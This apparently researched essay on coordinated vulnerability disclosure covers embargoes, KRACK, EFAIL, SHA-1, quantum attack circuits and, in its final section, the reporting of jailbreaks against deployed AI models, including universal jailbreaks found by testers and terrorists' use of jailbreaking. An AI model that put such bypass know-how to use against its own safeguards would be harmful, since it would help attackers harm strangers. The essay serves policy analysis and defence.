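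Some embargoes also exceed the 14-day maximum. Openwall's statistics for January to October 2026 show a median embargo of 6.73 days across 139 reports, but one lasted 57.65 days, and every month from March to July had at least one longer than 17 days. Solar Designer, who runs the list, conceded in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again* (2023) that 14 days might be too short for some fixes, especially for processor flaws. He thought the list had been lucky to receive almost no reports of such flaws.

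### Why a fixed date changes what vendors do

If a researcher promises to hold an attack back until the fix is ready, the vendor controls the publication date. Project Zero's researchers had worked that way for more than a decade before they adopted deadlines. Many fixes took over six months, and some never arrived. Under a fixed deadline, a slow vendor has to explain to its customers why it hasn't fixed a published flaw.

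Google Project Zero counted 1,927 reports between February 2015, when it introduced the grace period, and July 2025. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period. The team disclosed the remaining 60 without a patch. In its whole history, it has extended the deadline in only ten cases. One covered the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, which took 216 days.

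These figures are good evidence that vendors can meet a deadline, but weaker evidence that deadlines make users safer. Project Zero has no comparison group, and its account of the slow years before includes no numbers. It also acknowledges that some vendors moved its reports ahead of those from people who set no deadline, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying fixes for other finders' reports. Project Zero hopes that vendors would invest more in repairs if everybody set deadlines, which is plausible for Apple but much less so for a project run by three volunteers.

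On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 57 closed reports from that year, half of them closed within 42 days. Six others were past their deadline. Five of the six concerned Android or Google's own Pixel phones, and the two oldest had been open for 231 days.

The page is part of an experiment that Willis (2025) announced. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero publishes the product's name and the deadline, but no technical details. Companies that build on the product then know that a fix is coming and can ask about it. A similar notice in February 2017 might have prompted Estonia to ask Infineon months earlier about the chips in its identity cards. Project Zero argues that a product's name doesn't really help attackers, because all complex software has flaws. That argument is less reassuring for a small library that fits in a single language-model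 prompt.

### KRACK: OpenBSD repairs early

When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on an encryption key. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef of KU Leuven found an attack on this exchange, which he named KRACK. An attacker could block the phone's last message, which made the access point repeat the third. The phone then installed the same key again and restarted its packet counter. As a result, it encrypted new data with the same stream of random-looking bits it had used for old data, and an attacker within radio range could decrypt traffic without knowing the password.

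Vanhoef began telling vendors around 14 July and wrote to OpenBSD, a free operating system, on 15 July. He proposed to publish around the end of August. Theo de Raadt, who leads OpenBSD, objected that withholding a finished patch for a month discourages the volunteers who write it. As a compromise, Vanhoef let OpenBSD release its patch quietly.

Vanhoef then realised how many products were vulnerable and brought in CERT/CC, which sent a broad notice to vendors on 28 August. Publication moved to 16 October, 49 days after that notice. OpenBSD released its patch on 30 August anyway.

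Vanhoef later said that allowing OpenBSD to release the patch had been a mistake, because other people could have worked out the attack from it. He said he would tell OpenBSD about flaws closer to the end of the embargo in future. Stefan Sperling, the OpenBSD developer who handled the report, replied that the project had kept to the original agreement and that Vanhoef had approved the release. Sperling argued that waiting longer would have left OpenBSD's users exposed to an unknown number of insiders who had heard about the flaw.

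Sperling has the better case that OpenBSD kept its word, but Vanhoef is right about the risk. OpenBSD's users gained 47 days of protection, while users of every other vulnerable product faced the danger that somebody would work out the attack from the patch. Nobody appears to have done so before October. The two sides could have avoided the quarrel by agreeing at the start whether OpenBSD's permission to patch early would still hold if the disclosure date moved.

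According to Open Source For You's *Public Linux Code Commits Trigger Early Dirty Frag Disclosure*, public changes to the Linux kernel in 2026 exposed a flaw called Dirty Frag before complete patches were ready. The flaw lets an ordinary user take over a machine. Project Zero and Openwall both generally treat a public fix as disclosure, even if its author doesn't mention security.

### EFAIL: the warning comes a day early

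EFAIL is a set of attacks on encrypted email that a German and Belgian team published in 2018. The attacker needs a copy of an encrypted message. In the simplest version, the attacker puts this copy inside a new email, between two pieces of HTML that together form the address of an image. The recipient's mail program decrypts the message, treats the text as part of the address, and sends it to the attacker's server when it tries to load the image. The team found leaks of this general kind in 23 of the 35 S/MIME programs it tested and 10 of the 28 OpenPGP programs.

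The team had been reporting the problem to vendors since late 2017 and planned to publish on 15 May 2018. On 14 May, team member Sebastian Schinzel announced on Twitter that the attacks might reveal old encrypted emails and that no reliable fix existed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had seen the research, told people to disable or uninstall tools that decrypt email automatically. Details spread within hours, and the team released the full paper that day.

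They defended the early warning, saying it let people at high risk protect themselves before attackers had instructions. The EFF described its advice as a temporary precaution. Werner Koch, the main developer of the encryption program GnuPG, called the EFF's warning overblown. His project blamed mail programs that load images from encrypted messages or ignore GnuPG's warning that someone may have altered a message.

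GnuPG's objection was reasonable, because a user who read only that PGP was broken might have switched to unencrypted email, which is much easier to spy on. But to a journalist with years of sensitive messages, it didn't much matter which program was at fault. The advice to stop automatic decryption was sound, but the one-day delay before the paper came out was a weakness. The warning named the products and the effect, which encouraged specialists to guess the method, while the people it was meant to help couldn't judge whether it applied to them. Publishing the paper and the advice together would have given up only a day's notice, which users barely got anyway.

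### How often somebody else finds the same flaw

An embargo protects users only while no attacker knows about the flaw. Before AI systems could find flaws in large numbers, three studies tried to measure how often a second person finds the same flaw.

In 2005 Andy Ozment looked at Microsoft's security bulletins and found that just under 8% of the flaws had more than one independent finder. His count depended on whom Microsoft chose to credit.

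*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research institute RAND, used records of 207 exploits from a private group that develops them. Most of the exploits were for flaws that the vendors hadn't known about. On average, a flaw lasted 6.9 years before someone outside the group made it public. In a typical year, outsiders disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile, and over 90 days they disclosed less than 1%.

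In *Taking Stock*, published the same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in Firefox, Chromium, Android and the cryptographic library OpenSSL, and counted those that two or more people had reported independently. They estimated that someone else independently finds 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities within a year. For Android, the rate was 13.9% within 60 days and about 20% within 90.

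The gap between 5.7% and 15–20% probably comes more from differences in the flaws and the searchers than from mistakes in either study. The private group wanted flaws that would stay secret, so it had reason to look where few others did. The people who reported flaws in Chromium or Android were often searching the same popular code with similar tools, and companies paid them for what they found.

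Both methods also miss some rediscoveries. RAND could count a second discovery only if somebody disclosed it, so its figures leave out spy agencies that quietly found the same flaw. Herr, Schneier and Morris could count only reported flaws, and people stop reporting a flaw once it has a fix. If a flaw is fixed in three weeks, there is little time for a second person to report it, even if many others would have found it later. Neither study measured how many flaws criminals find and use, which is q in the decision model.

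The Android figure is the better guide for an ordinary bug in popular software, and RAND's suits an obscure flaw that took unusual skill to find. But both figures come from a period when searching for flaws required a skilled person's time.

### The argument that AI makes embargoes pointless

In a message quoted by Willison (2026), the Linux kernel developer Willy Tarreau said that the kernel's security list received two or three reports a week around 2024 and five to ten a day in early 2026. He said that most of the recent reports were correct, and that there were now daily cases of two people reporting the same bug, which had never happened before.

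On 28 April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security repairs for the cloud software OpenStack, posted *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* to oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in free software. Stanley (2026) wrote that he was tempted to assume that anyone could easily rediscover a flaw found with a large language model (LLM), and to stop handling such flaws under embargo. He also feared that companies train their models on users' conversations, so a maintainer who asked a model for help with a secret flaw might expose it to other users.

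The training worry is the weaker of the two. Stanley himself passed on a colleague's estimate that new data takes about six months to reach a public model, longer than his project's 90-day maximum. His other reasons were that volunteers who had to manage a flood of reports privately were making mistakes that broke embargoes, and that more people could help if the reports were public.

Other maintainers also described duplicate reports. Lang (2026), from Red Hat's cryptography team, said that independent groups using LLMs were reporting the same flaw to the company while the flaw was still under embargo. Bagnall (2026) estimated that Samba, a file-sharing program, gets more than one report for perhaps a third of its valid security bugs. Tarreau had seen up to three reports of the same kernel flaw within two days.

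These are estimates by busy people, and the Samba figure has no time limit, so it isn't directly comparable with the 15–20% from 2017. The duplicates also come from people who report what they find. They show that searches overlap, but concluding that criminals know of the same flaws requires a further, fairly small inference.

Dahlman (2026) objected that a flaw found by a small model on a home computer differs from one that Anthropic spent tens of thousands of dollars to find. He also doubted that ending embargoes would bring fixes sooner, because models had lowered the cost of finding flaws more than the cost of fixing them. He argued that more public emergencies would only interrupt the few people able to write a fix. Tarreau (2026) disagreed about the cost, arguing that a determined attacker could run a small model several times and guide it towards the same bug.

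Gutmann (2026) made an observation that complicates both positions. When he repeated a query to Claude, it found at least some different flaws each time, and he wasn't sure whether that was better or worse. It probably depends on how many people are looking. If the results vary, one stranger running one search is less likely to find a particular flaw, but a thousand strangers will cover more of the code between them.

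The sharpest protest came from ROI AI (2026), a commercial reporter who had sent OpenStack about a dozen flaws and said that Stanley had yet to call any of them a duplicate. He was dismayed that the project had made one serious report public, and said he wouldn't have sent it if he had known. One contributor's experience proves little about duplicates, but a project that publishes reports against their authors' wishes may receive fewer of them.

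For his own software, Tarreau had compromised by releasing fixes at once and leaving out details that would help an attacker, but this also caused problems. In an exchange with Greg KH (2026), Yves-Alexis Perez complained that such fixes hide security changes from the people who package the software, who then miss some of them. Bagnall added that LLMs make it easier to turn a patch into an attack, so it matters more than before that everyone patches at the same time. That strengthens Vanhoef's side of the KRACK dispute and weakens the case for a quiet early fix.

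A day after raising this argument, Stanley said that for now he would keep telling colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes and to be careful with shared models when working on secret flaws. This advice didn't go as far as his argument.

The kernel developers went further. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, proposed in May that any security bug found with ordinary AI tools should be public. Tarreau mostly agreed but wanted an exception for finders who had worked unusually hard, though he noted that most reporters wrongly think they qualify. The Linux kernel documentation now tells anyone who found a bug with AI help to treat it as public, even if they have good reason to think it isn't. They must still withhold the *reproducer*, the code that triggers the flaw, and send it to maintainers only on request.

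It can be reasonable to publish a flaw but withhold the demonstration, because many people who could run a finished program couldn't, or wouldn't bother to, write one from a description. Openwall applies similar reasoning. A finder who shared exploit code with the distributions' list may withhold it from the public for up to 30 days after publishing a description of the flaw.

### Flaws in cryptographic libraries

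Cryptographic libraries are good targets for this kind of search because their code is usually public and the standards specify what it should do. In January 2026 OpenSSL's developers announced twelve vulnerabilities, and the security company AISLE said its AI system had found all of them. Some had been in the code since the 1990s, even though OpenSSL protects much of the internet's traffic and experts have studied it for years.

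Neither AISLE's results nor the library flaws that Anthropic found with Claude Mythos Preview show how often another searcher would have found the same errors. Lang's report is more relevant because his team looks after cryptographic software, but he gave no count and named no library.

The OpenSSL bugs favour a short embargo, although their age can be used to argue either way. A flaw that nobody found in 25 years may seem safe to keep quiet about for another 90 days. But for most of that time nobody had a tool that could read the whole library at low cost, and many people now have one, so the recent past is a better guide.

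### Where a short wait is enough, and where it isn't

Stanley's argument fits a programming error in public code, found with a widely available model and a simple request. Maintainers can often repair such an error in days. Even then, a short embargo may be worth keeping, so that users of every distribution receive the patch together. If a third of flaws had a second finder within 90 days, and the chance were the same every day, only about 6% would have one within 14 days, so the risk of a two-week embargo would be fairly small. The risk is higher if discoveries cluster, as they would if everybody tried a new model in the same week. The kernel team's experience of same-day duplicates suggests that discoveries do cluster.

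How long to hold an attack back also depends on the maintainers' capacity. *Brace for Upgrades* (Špaček, Lexis and colleagues, May 2026), written by developers of several programs that look up internet addresses, says that fewer than 10% of the reports to one program, BIND, described a valid vulnerability, and about 5% of those to another. It lists the risk of rediscovery and broken embargoes among the developers' problems. ISC's *Prepare for more frequent BIND security updates* (2026) describes more than ten times the usual number of reports. A team in that position can't prepare every repair in private, so it makes sense to save embargoes for the serious flaws.

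The argument for publishing immediately is much weaker for a flaw in a protocol or a chip, such as Terrapin or ROCA, because it wouldn't speed up the repair. A high chance of rediscovery is a reason to warn the most exposed users early and to press for a faster repair. It also matters whether outsiders can examine the target. An attacker can give an AI model the code of a public library, but has to extract the code from a smartcard or a police radio first.

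There is too little evidence to estimate how often mathematical attacks are independently rediscovered. The expense of a search offers some protection, since few people will spend $100,000 on one that may fail, but another team still attacked HAWK with a different model at about the same time. Prices also fall, so an estimate of who could afford the search needs rechecking during a long embargo.

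A finder who used a model can partly test how easily others could find the same flaw. They can run a cheaper, widely available model on the same code several times, without hints and on a machine they control. If it finds the flaw in three runs out of ten, a 90-day embargo is hard to justify for anything the maintainers could repair in a week. If it never finds the flaw, that is only mildly reassuring, because somebody else may ask a better question.

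## When the only repair is to replace the algorithm

Deadlines of 14, 45 or 90 days are set on the assumption that somebody can write a repair. If the flaw is in the mathematics of a standard algorithm, nobody can, and users have to move to a different algorithm. That can mean changing standards, libraries, devices and keys, which takes years even for a rich company. According to Babbush and Neven, Google has worked on its move to post-quantum cryptography since 2016 and has set 2029 as its target.

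An attack that can be fixed only by replacing the algorithm fits neither custom. People depend on the algorithm, so publishing could hurt them. But a private report works when a few maintainers can repair a product for everybody, and here every organisation that uses the algorithm has to act, which is too many to warn in confidence. These organisations also need to know what resources the attack requires, because that determines how quickly they have to act.

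### SHA-1: a 90-day delay that lasted two days

On 23 February 2017, researchers from Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, announced the first practical collision in SHA-1, a hash function then more than 20 years old. They had found two files with the same hash value. In *Announcing the first SHA1 collision*, Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues (2017) put the work at about nine quintillion (2^63) hash computations. It took the equivalent of 6,500 years on one ordinary processor plus 110 years on one graphics processor.

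The news was partly expected, since Stevens had published the theory in 2013 and Chrome's developers had announced in 2014 that they would phase out SHA-1. The team released two PDF files with different contents and the same hash, so anyone could check the claim in seconds. They also offered a free tool for detecting such files. Following Google's disclosure policy, they waited 90 days before releasing the program that would let others make their own colliding PDFs.

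The delay achieved little. SHA-1 reads a file in blocks and carries forward only a short summary of what it has read. Once the beginnings of two files collide, adding the same ending to both keeps their hashes equal. The published PDFs therefore contained the result of the attack's most demanding computation, and anyone could reuse it with new contents. Two days after the announcement, Slashdot's *Apache Subversion Fails SHA-1 Collision Test, Exploit Moves Into The Wild* reported that people could download a script to do this.

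The two PDFs also corrupted the code repository of the browser engine WebKit when its developers tried to add them as a test, according to Softpedia's *Intensions were great, but the implementation not so much* (2017). The repository ran on Subversion, which relied on SHA-1 to tell files apart.

Critics objected both to Google's 90-day wait and to its plan to release the code. Gutmann (2017), in *Google announces practical SHA-1 collision attack*, compared the wait to a warning not to try something with your own aircraft carrier, since the attack needed a nation-state's resources. He was right about making a collision from scratch, but the program Google was holding back didn't need a new collision. Dark Reading's *Google's SHA-1 Countdown Clock Could Undermine Enterprise Security* found it alarming that Google would release working code at all. That worry was more reasonable, although a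 script had already made Google's release date irrelevant.

### Google's estimates for elliptic curves

In elliptic-curve cryptography, the secret key is a very large number, *k*. The public key is the result of adding a fixed point on a curve to itself *k* times. An ordinary computer can calculate the public key from *k* quickly but can't feasibly work back to *k*. A large quantum computer could recover *k* with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. Bitcoin and Ethereum both use a curve called secp256k1 to sign payments, so anyone who could run Shor's algorithm on that curve could spend other people's money.

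The difficulty of such an attack depends on how many physical qubits, logical qubits and Toffoli gates it needs. A *physical qubit* is a piece of hardware that stores the quantum equivalent of a bit, and it makes frequent errors. Error correction combines hundreds of physical qubits into one *logical qubit*, which is reliable enough for a long calculation. A *Toffoli gate* is an operation that flips one bit if two others are both 1. It is slow to perform on an error-corrected machine, so the number of Toffoli gates largely determines how long the calculation takes. A *circuit* is the complete list of operations in the calculation.

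At the end of March 2026, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues) announced two circuits for attacking secp256k1. One uses fewer than 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other fewer than 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. The team estimated that either would run on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits. An earlier design by Daniel Litinski needed about 200 million gates and 9 million physical qubits.

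The calculation would take 18 minutes with the faster circuit and 23 with the other. Half of it doesn't depend on the victim's key, so an attacker could do that half in advance and finish 9 to 12 minutes after seeing the key. Bitcoin confirms a new block of payments about every 10 minutes, so the attacker might sometimes intercept a payment, work out the key and redirect the money before the network confirmed the original.

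Nobody has built such a machine. Babbush and colleagues nevertheless kept the circuits secret and published a zero-knowledge proof in their place.

### What the proof shows

They wrote a program that tests a secret circuit and counts its gates and qubits. They ran the program inside software that records every step of a computation and turns the record into a short proof. Anyone can use this proof to check that the program ran correctly and the circuit passed, without seeing the circuit.

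The proof covers only one step of Shor's algorithm, the addition of two points on the curve. It shows that Google has a circuit for this step that uses at most 1,175 logical qubits and an average of at most 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and that the circuit gave the right answer in all 9,024 test additions. For Google's other circuit, the limits are 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates.

The program generated the test inputs from the circuit itself, so that Google could not pick easy ones. If a circuit failed on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing all 9,024 tests would be at most 0.99^9024, or about 2^-130. Google could have changed a trivial detail of the circuit to get new tests, but no realistic number of attempts would have made a pass likely. The proof therefore supports a success rate of at least 99%, which is good enough for an attacker, who can repeat a failed run.

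The cost of the whole attack comes from arithmetic outside the proof. Shor's algorithm needs 28 of these additions, and each requires table lookups that cost another 3 × 2^16 Toffoli gates and 16 qubits. For the circuit with fewer qubits, that gives:

28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608) ≈ 81.1 million Toffoli gates

1,175 + 16 = 1,191 logical qubits

Both are within the announced limits. Specialists had published this way of building the algorithm years earlier, so there is little reason to doubt the step. The number of physical qubits and the running time are less certain, because they depend on the assumptions that about one operation in a thousand goes wrong and that the control electronics react within 10 microseconds. The proof does not address either assumption.

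Babbush and colleagues also point out that their proof system relies on elliptic curves, so someone with a large enough quantum computer could forge the proof.

### The forged proof

On 2 April, Simon (2026), in *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, asked pqc-forum whether anyone had independently reviewed the attack. He wrote that he usually doubted attacks that had undisclosed details and that no existing computer could run. Marin Ivezic, a quantum security consultant, replied that a zero-knowledge proof was arguably a stronger check than peer review for this type of claim. However, forging the proof did not require a quantum computer.

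About two weeks after Google's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits published a forged proof that it had a better circuit, with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. Google's checking software accepted the proof. The company's *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that the forgery exploited two bugs in the program that tested the circuits.

The program used each operation's code number twice, once to update the gate count and once to carry out the operation. Trail of Bits supplied numbers outside the permitted range, and the program carried out those operations without counting them. The program also failed to check that a gate's inputs and output were different qubits. This let Trail of Bits erase a qubit mid-calculation, which the rules for such circuits forbid. The forged circuit really used about 6 million Toffoli gates and could not have run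 on a quantum computer.

Google repaired the program. The ePrint record for the paper by Babbush and colleagues shows a revised version on 15 April, with a note about the bug. The circuits did not change, and Trail of Bits said the forgery did not affect Google's scientific claims. But a forger who reported a believable number of gates instead of zero might well have escaped notice. People who accepted the estimates in early April were relying more on the authors' reputations than they realised.

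Trail of Bits could find the bugs because Google had published the checking program with thorough instructions. This is a good argument for having others attack the checker before anyone relies on it, which would have been possible here without revealing the circuits.

### Open circuits after two months

On 1 June André Schrottenloher of Inria, a French research institute, published circuits that require similar resources, along with the code to build and test them. In *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), he wrote that he was following earlier researchers in making his results fully reproducible, and he left the argument about disclosure to others.

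The hardest part of adding two points is a division, which these circuits perform with a version of Euclid's algorithm. The algorithm repeatedly halves and subtracts a pair of numbers until they become very small, and it must apply matching steps to a second pair to get the result of the division. Schrottenloher's circuit finishes with the first pair before starting the second and keeps only a compact list of the steps to replay, so it never stores both pairs at once. This saves many qubits.

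Craig Gidney, who had found Google's more efficient method, confirmed the same day that Schrottenloher's key ideas matched his. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) explained that the secret had been highly vulnerable from the start. About four months before announcing the proof, the Google team had published the underlying multiplication technique in a paper on an unrelated quantum algorithm. They knew that a reader could connect that paper to the proof, and did not expect the secret to last the year.

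Other people soon went further. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which more than 100 people, working with AI agents, competed to reduce the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates. By 26 July they had reduced that product by 86% from the starting circuit. The contest's task was slightly easier than the one in Shor's algorithm because one of the two points was known in advance, so Long and colleagues also built a version suitable for the full algorithm. It worked on 99.8% of 100,000 random inputs.

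| Circuit for one point addition | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits (March) | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewer gates (March) | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits (June) | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates (June) | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| Long and colleagues, adapted contest circuit (September) | 1,162 | 1.7 million |

The teams count some resources differently, so the figures aren't perfectly comparable, but the downward trend is clear enough, and it continued into the autumn. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites a published design by Häner and colleagues that performs the whole attack with about 1,450 logical qubits and 40 million Toffoli gates. Google's faster circuit had a limit of 70 million gates for about the same number of qubits. Guang and colleagues then divided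 the attack into 102 smaller runs, each with 1,246 qubits and 11.9 million gates. This increases the total work but reduces how long the machine must go without an error.

### Google's case for withholding

Babbush and colleagues wanted defenders to have accurate estimates, because people who think an attack still takes a lot of resources may put off replacing their algorithms. But they thought criminals or hostile states could use a detailed circuit as a blueprint. They compared the attack to a hardware flaw, which often gets a longer embargo under coordinated disclosure than a flaw in ordinary software. They consulted the US government before publishing and urged other research teams to adopt the same method.

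Another reason they offered a proof was to distinguish their estimates from scaremongering. A cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence, so an unsupported claim that someone can break it may do damage even if it is false.

Gidney gives perhaps the best argument for withholding, though he later turned against it. He doesn't think a quantum computer able to break today's cryptography is likely within years, but he puts the chance above 10%. Some companies, especially hardware makers, might not replace their algorithms in time. If so, a published circuit could help attackers more than defenders.

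The comparison with an embargo has a serious weakness, because an embargo normally ends once users have a repair, and some of these users will never get one. Babbush and colleagues count more than 1.7 million bitcoin held under an early type of script that exposes the public key. Many of those coins are probably abandoned, and nobody can move a coin to a safer algorithm without its secret key. If publication had to wait until no vulnerable coins were left, the circuits might stay secret forever.

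The secrecy also may not have stopped anyone. In Simon's thread, Jeffrey Burdges saw no disclosure problem, because a well-funded attacker could hire people to reproduce the result. Anyone able to buy a computer with half a million qubits could also afford a few specialists. Schrottenloher's paper supports Burdges, since one researcher reproduced the result in two months.

Burdges also suspected that the proof was a way to attract publicity and gain time to finish other papers. Gidney says instead that it was a compromise after he met objections to publishing, and admits that he was easy to persuade because he had always wanted to publish such a proof. Simon's doubts were about evidence rather than motives, and open circuits that other people could run and improve answered them better than the proof had.

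### Gidney's reasons for giving it up

Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher and concluded, "We should just publish openly." One of his reasons was that refusing to share a solution attracts people to the problem. The contest is good evidence for this, because he says it resulted directly from Google's paper. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both papers. Schrottenloher's result is weaker evidence, since he already worked on quantum attacks and might have tried the problem anyway.

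Gidney also argued that a problem becomes easier once people know it has a solution. The timing is consistent with that. Google's multiplication technique had been public for about four months before the announcement, and apparently nobody outside Google had published its use against elliptic curves. Schrottenloher did so two months after the announcement. He also had Google's exact figures as a target. But one case is not enough to separate the effect of knowing that a solution exists from the effect of the extra publicity.

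His last reason was that criminals and governments can learn from a proof whom to threaten. The events of 2026 don't test this, because the circuits are useless to a thief until somebody builds a computer that can run them. Publishing the circuits openly removes the danger, since nobody needs to threaten Gidney for something anyone can download.

### The comparison with nuclear fission

Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, had heard about the result before its release. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, he compared the situation to early research on the atomic bomb. Physicists published freely on fission in 1939, but when Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in 1940 how much uranium-235 a chain reaction would need, they did not publish the answer. Aaronson wondered whether quantum computing researchers would soon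 start withholding results too.

The cryptographers Aaronson most respected disagreed strongly, telling him that their field had decades of experience with this question and that the answer was to publish. If publishing frightened people who still used vulnerable systems, they said, perhaps those people needed to be frightened. Aaronson also suspected, correctly, that other groups would soon find a smaller circuit once they knew one existed.

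The comparison with fission doesn't fit what Google did. Frisch and Peierls kept their estimate of the critical mass secret because it was small enough to make a bomb feasible. Google published its estimate of the resources a quantum attack would need and withheld only the working. Following the fission precedent would have meant announcing nothing, which would have left defenders relying on estimates that were far too high. Defenders can also switch to post-quantum algorithms if they hear in time, and nobody had a similar option against the bomb.

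Some institutions may stay silent anyway. Ivezic, in *The Coming CRQC Blackout* (2026), predicts that company lawyers and security officials will learn from Google's two months that partial disclosure fails, and will stop announcing results altogether. He sells advice on quantum risk, and says he can't verify the rumours of withheld results that prompted his article. His prediction is still plausible, because rivals can't try to match a result they have never heard of, and IBM kept differential cryptanalysis secret for well over a decade.

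Ivezic nevertheless prefers openness, since defenders worldwide plan from the same papers. He points to Oratomic, a quantum hardware company that openly published its own estimates on the same day as Google. Its researchers calculated that Shor's algorithm could run on roughly 10,000 to 26,000 neutral-atom qubits, though far more slowly than on Google's proposed machine. They argued that credible numbers would give researchers, companies and governments something better than speculation to work from.

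As long as nobody can run the attack, Oratomic's choice seems the better one. Defenders have time to use the information, and secrecy mainly slows down the people checking it.

### If an attack works immediately

That conclusion holds only if years pass between publication and the first real attack. When Anthropic published its AES and HAWK results in July 2026, it asked how researchers should react if a language model found an attack that immediately affected deployed cryptography. The company wrote that the answer would need input from academia, government and industry, and planned a workshop on language models in cryptography research.

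The quantum researchers who published in September and November continued to release their methods, but their attacks need a machine that doesn't exist. The US government already has a Vulnerabilities Equities Process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws it discovers. Ivezic's article proposes a similar process for quantum attacks, with published criteria and a preference for disclosure, and the proposal could apply more widely. Such a process would be more predictable than improvised orders, but a government that can read its rivals' messages with a new attack has a strong reason to delay disclosing it.

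Suppose a model found a way to forge signatures under a widely used standard with a week of rented computing. The experience with SHA-1 and Google suggests that the finder shouldn't announce the attack, or its cost, until they are prepared for the method to become public. Keeping the method secret for two days or two months wouldn't give most users enough time to replace the algorithm. Once other teams know that an attack exists, they can now ask their own models to search for it, and a second team attacked HAWK even without such a hint.

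A short private period could still help if the finder used it to reach the few organisations that can protect many people at once. Browser makers and large cloud companies can turn off an algorithm with an update if their software already includes a replacement. The finder could then publish the warning and the method together, with advice on what to use instead. Waiting longer for the owners of smartcards or old industrial equipment would make little sense, because most of them wouldn't know they had anything to replace.

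For evidence, Ivezic suggests demonstrations on public challenges, such as signing a message with a key the finder was never given. These are much easier to check than Google's proof. But the SHA-1 team's PDFs revealed the part of their attack that took the most computation, so the finder should first ask another specialist what the demonstration reveals.

The choice would be much easier if vendors had combined two unrelated algorithms in most products, as xx messenger did. A finder could then publish an attack on one algorithm immediately, and users would still have the other while they replaced the broken one.

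## Disclosing jailbreaks of deployed AI models

If an AI model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can update it for all customers at once, which nobody can do with a cryptographic algorithm. This should make jailbreaks easy to handle through coordinated disclosure, but most developers have no proper channel for reporting them, and there are no agreed deadlines or standards for judging how serious a jailbreak is.

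A *jailbreak* is a way of getting a deployed AI model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. Some safeguards come from training the model itself. Others are *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. A *universal* jailbreak works on a wide range of forbidden requests, while a narrow one works on only a few.

### Who gets hurt and who can repair it

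An attack on a messaging app hurts its users, whereas the user of a jailbroken model is normally the attacker and the victims are strangers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to help them design explosives. The people it attacks can't protect themselves by installing an update or switching to another chatbot. This makes one of the main arguments for full disclosure, that people need a warning to protect themselves, much weaker for jailbreaks. The public still has an interest in knowing how well the safeguards work, but it can learn that without seeing a working prompt.

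Only the developer can repair a hosted model, and users don't have to install the repair. So in the model of waiting used earlier for attacks on cryptography, L, the number of days that users stay exposed after a repair is ready, is close to zero. The repair also doesn't reveal the attack, because attackers can't read a classifier on the developer's server as they can read a patch to public code.

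The developer can also check whether other people have already used a reported jailbreak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company keeps customers' data from that model for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks. The company can search that data for the reported method. The maintainers of a cryptographic library usually don't know who has exploited a flaw in it.

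None of this applies to an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. Its developer can't recall the copies, so a private report improves only the next version. These models are more like the faulty Infineon chips, except that the people running them often don't want to replace them.

### A quick repair is often a partial one

A patch for a programming error usually removes the error completely, while a repair to a classifier makes an attack less likely to succeed. After a jailbreak report in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier for its model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the classifier blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. If it blocked exactly 99% and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A cryptographer would call a forgery that works one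 time in a hundred a serious break, but the same success rate is less serious for a hosted model because the developer can notice 99 blocked attempts and close the account. Anthropic also says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

A repair may also leave related jailbreaks working. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the think tank Center for a New American Security, reports that testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours of testing Anthropic's defences in January 2026. In February, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, developed a stronger method of attack. In April, it found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The two results involve different companies' models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the new method, but a good test result can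 evidently go out of date within months.

Developers disagree about how much a report helps. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so a disclosure programme is the wrong way to handle them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both claims can be true of different jailbreaks, and even a partial fix is useful if it makes the attacker start again.

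Repairs to safeguards also get in the way of honest users. Anthropic's new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, whereas the repair for the Terrapin attack on SSH connections didn't stop anyone from doing legitimate work. A developer who blocks everything that resembles a reported jailbreak may do more harm than the jailbreak did.

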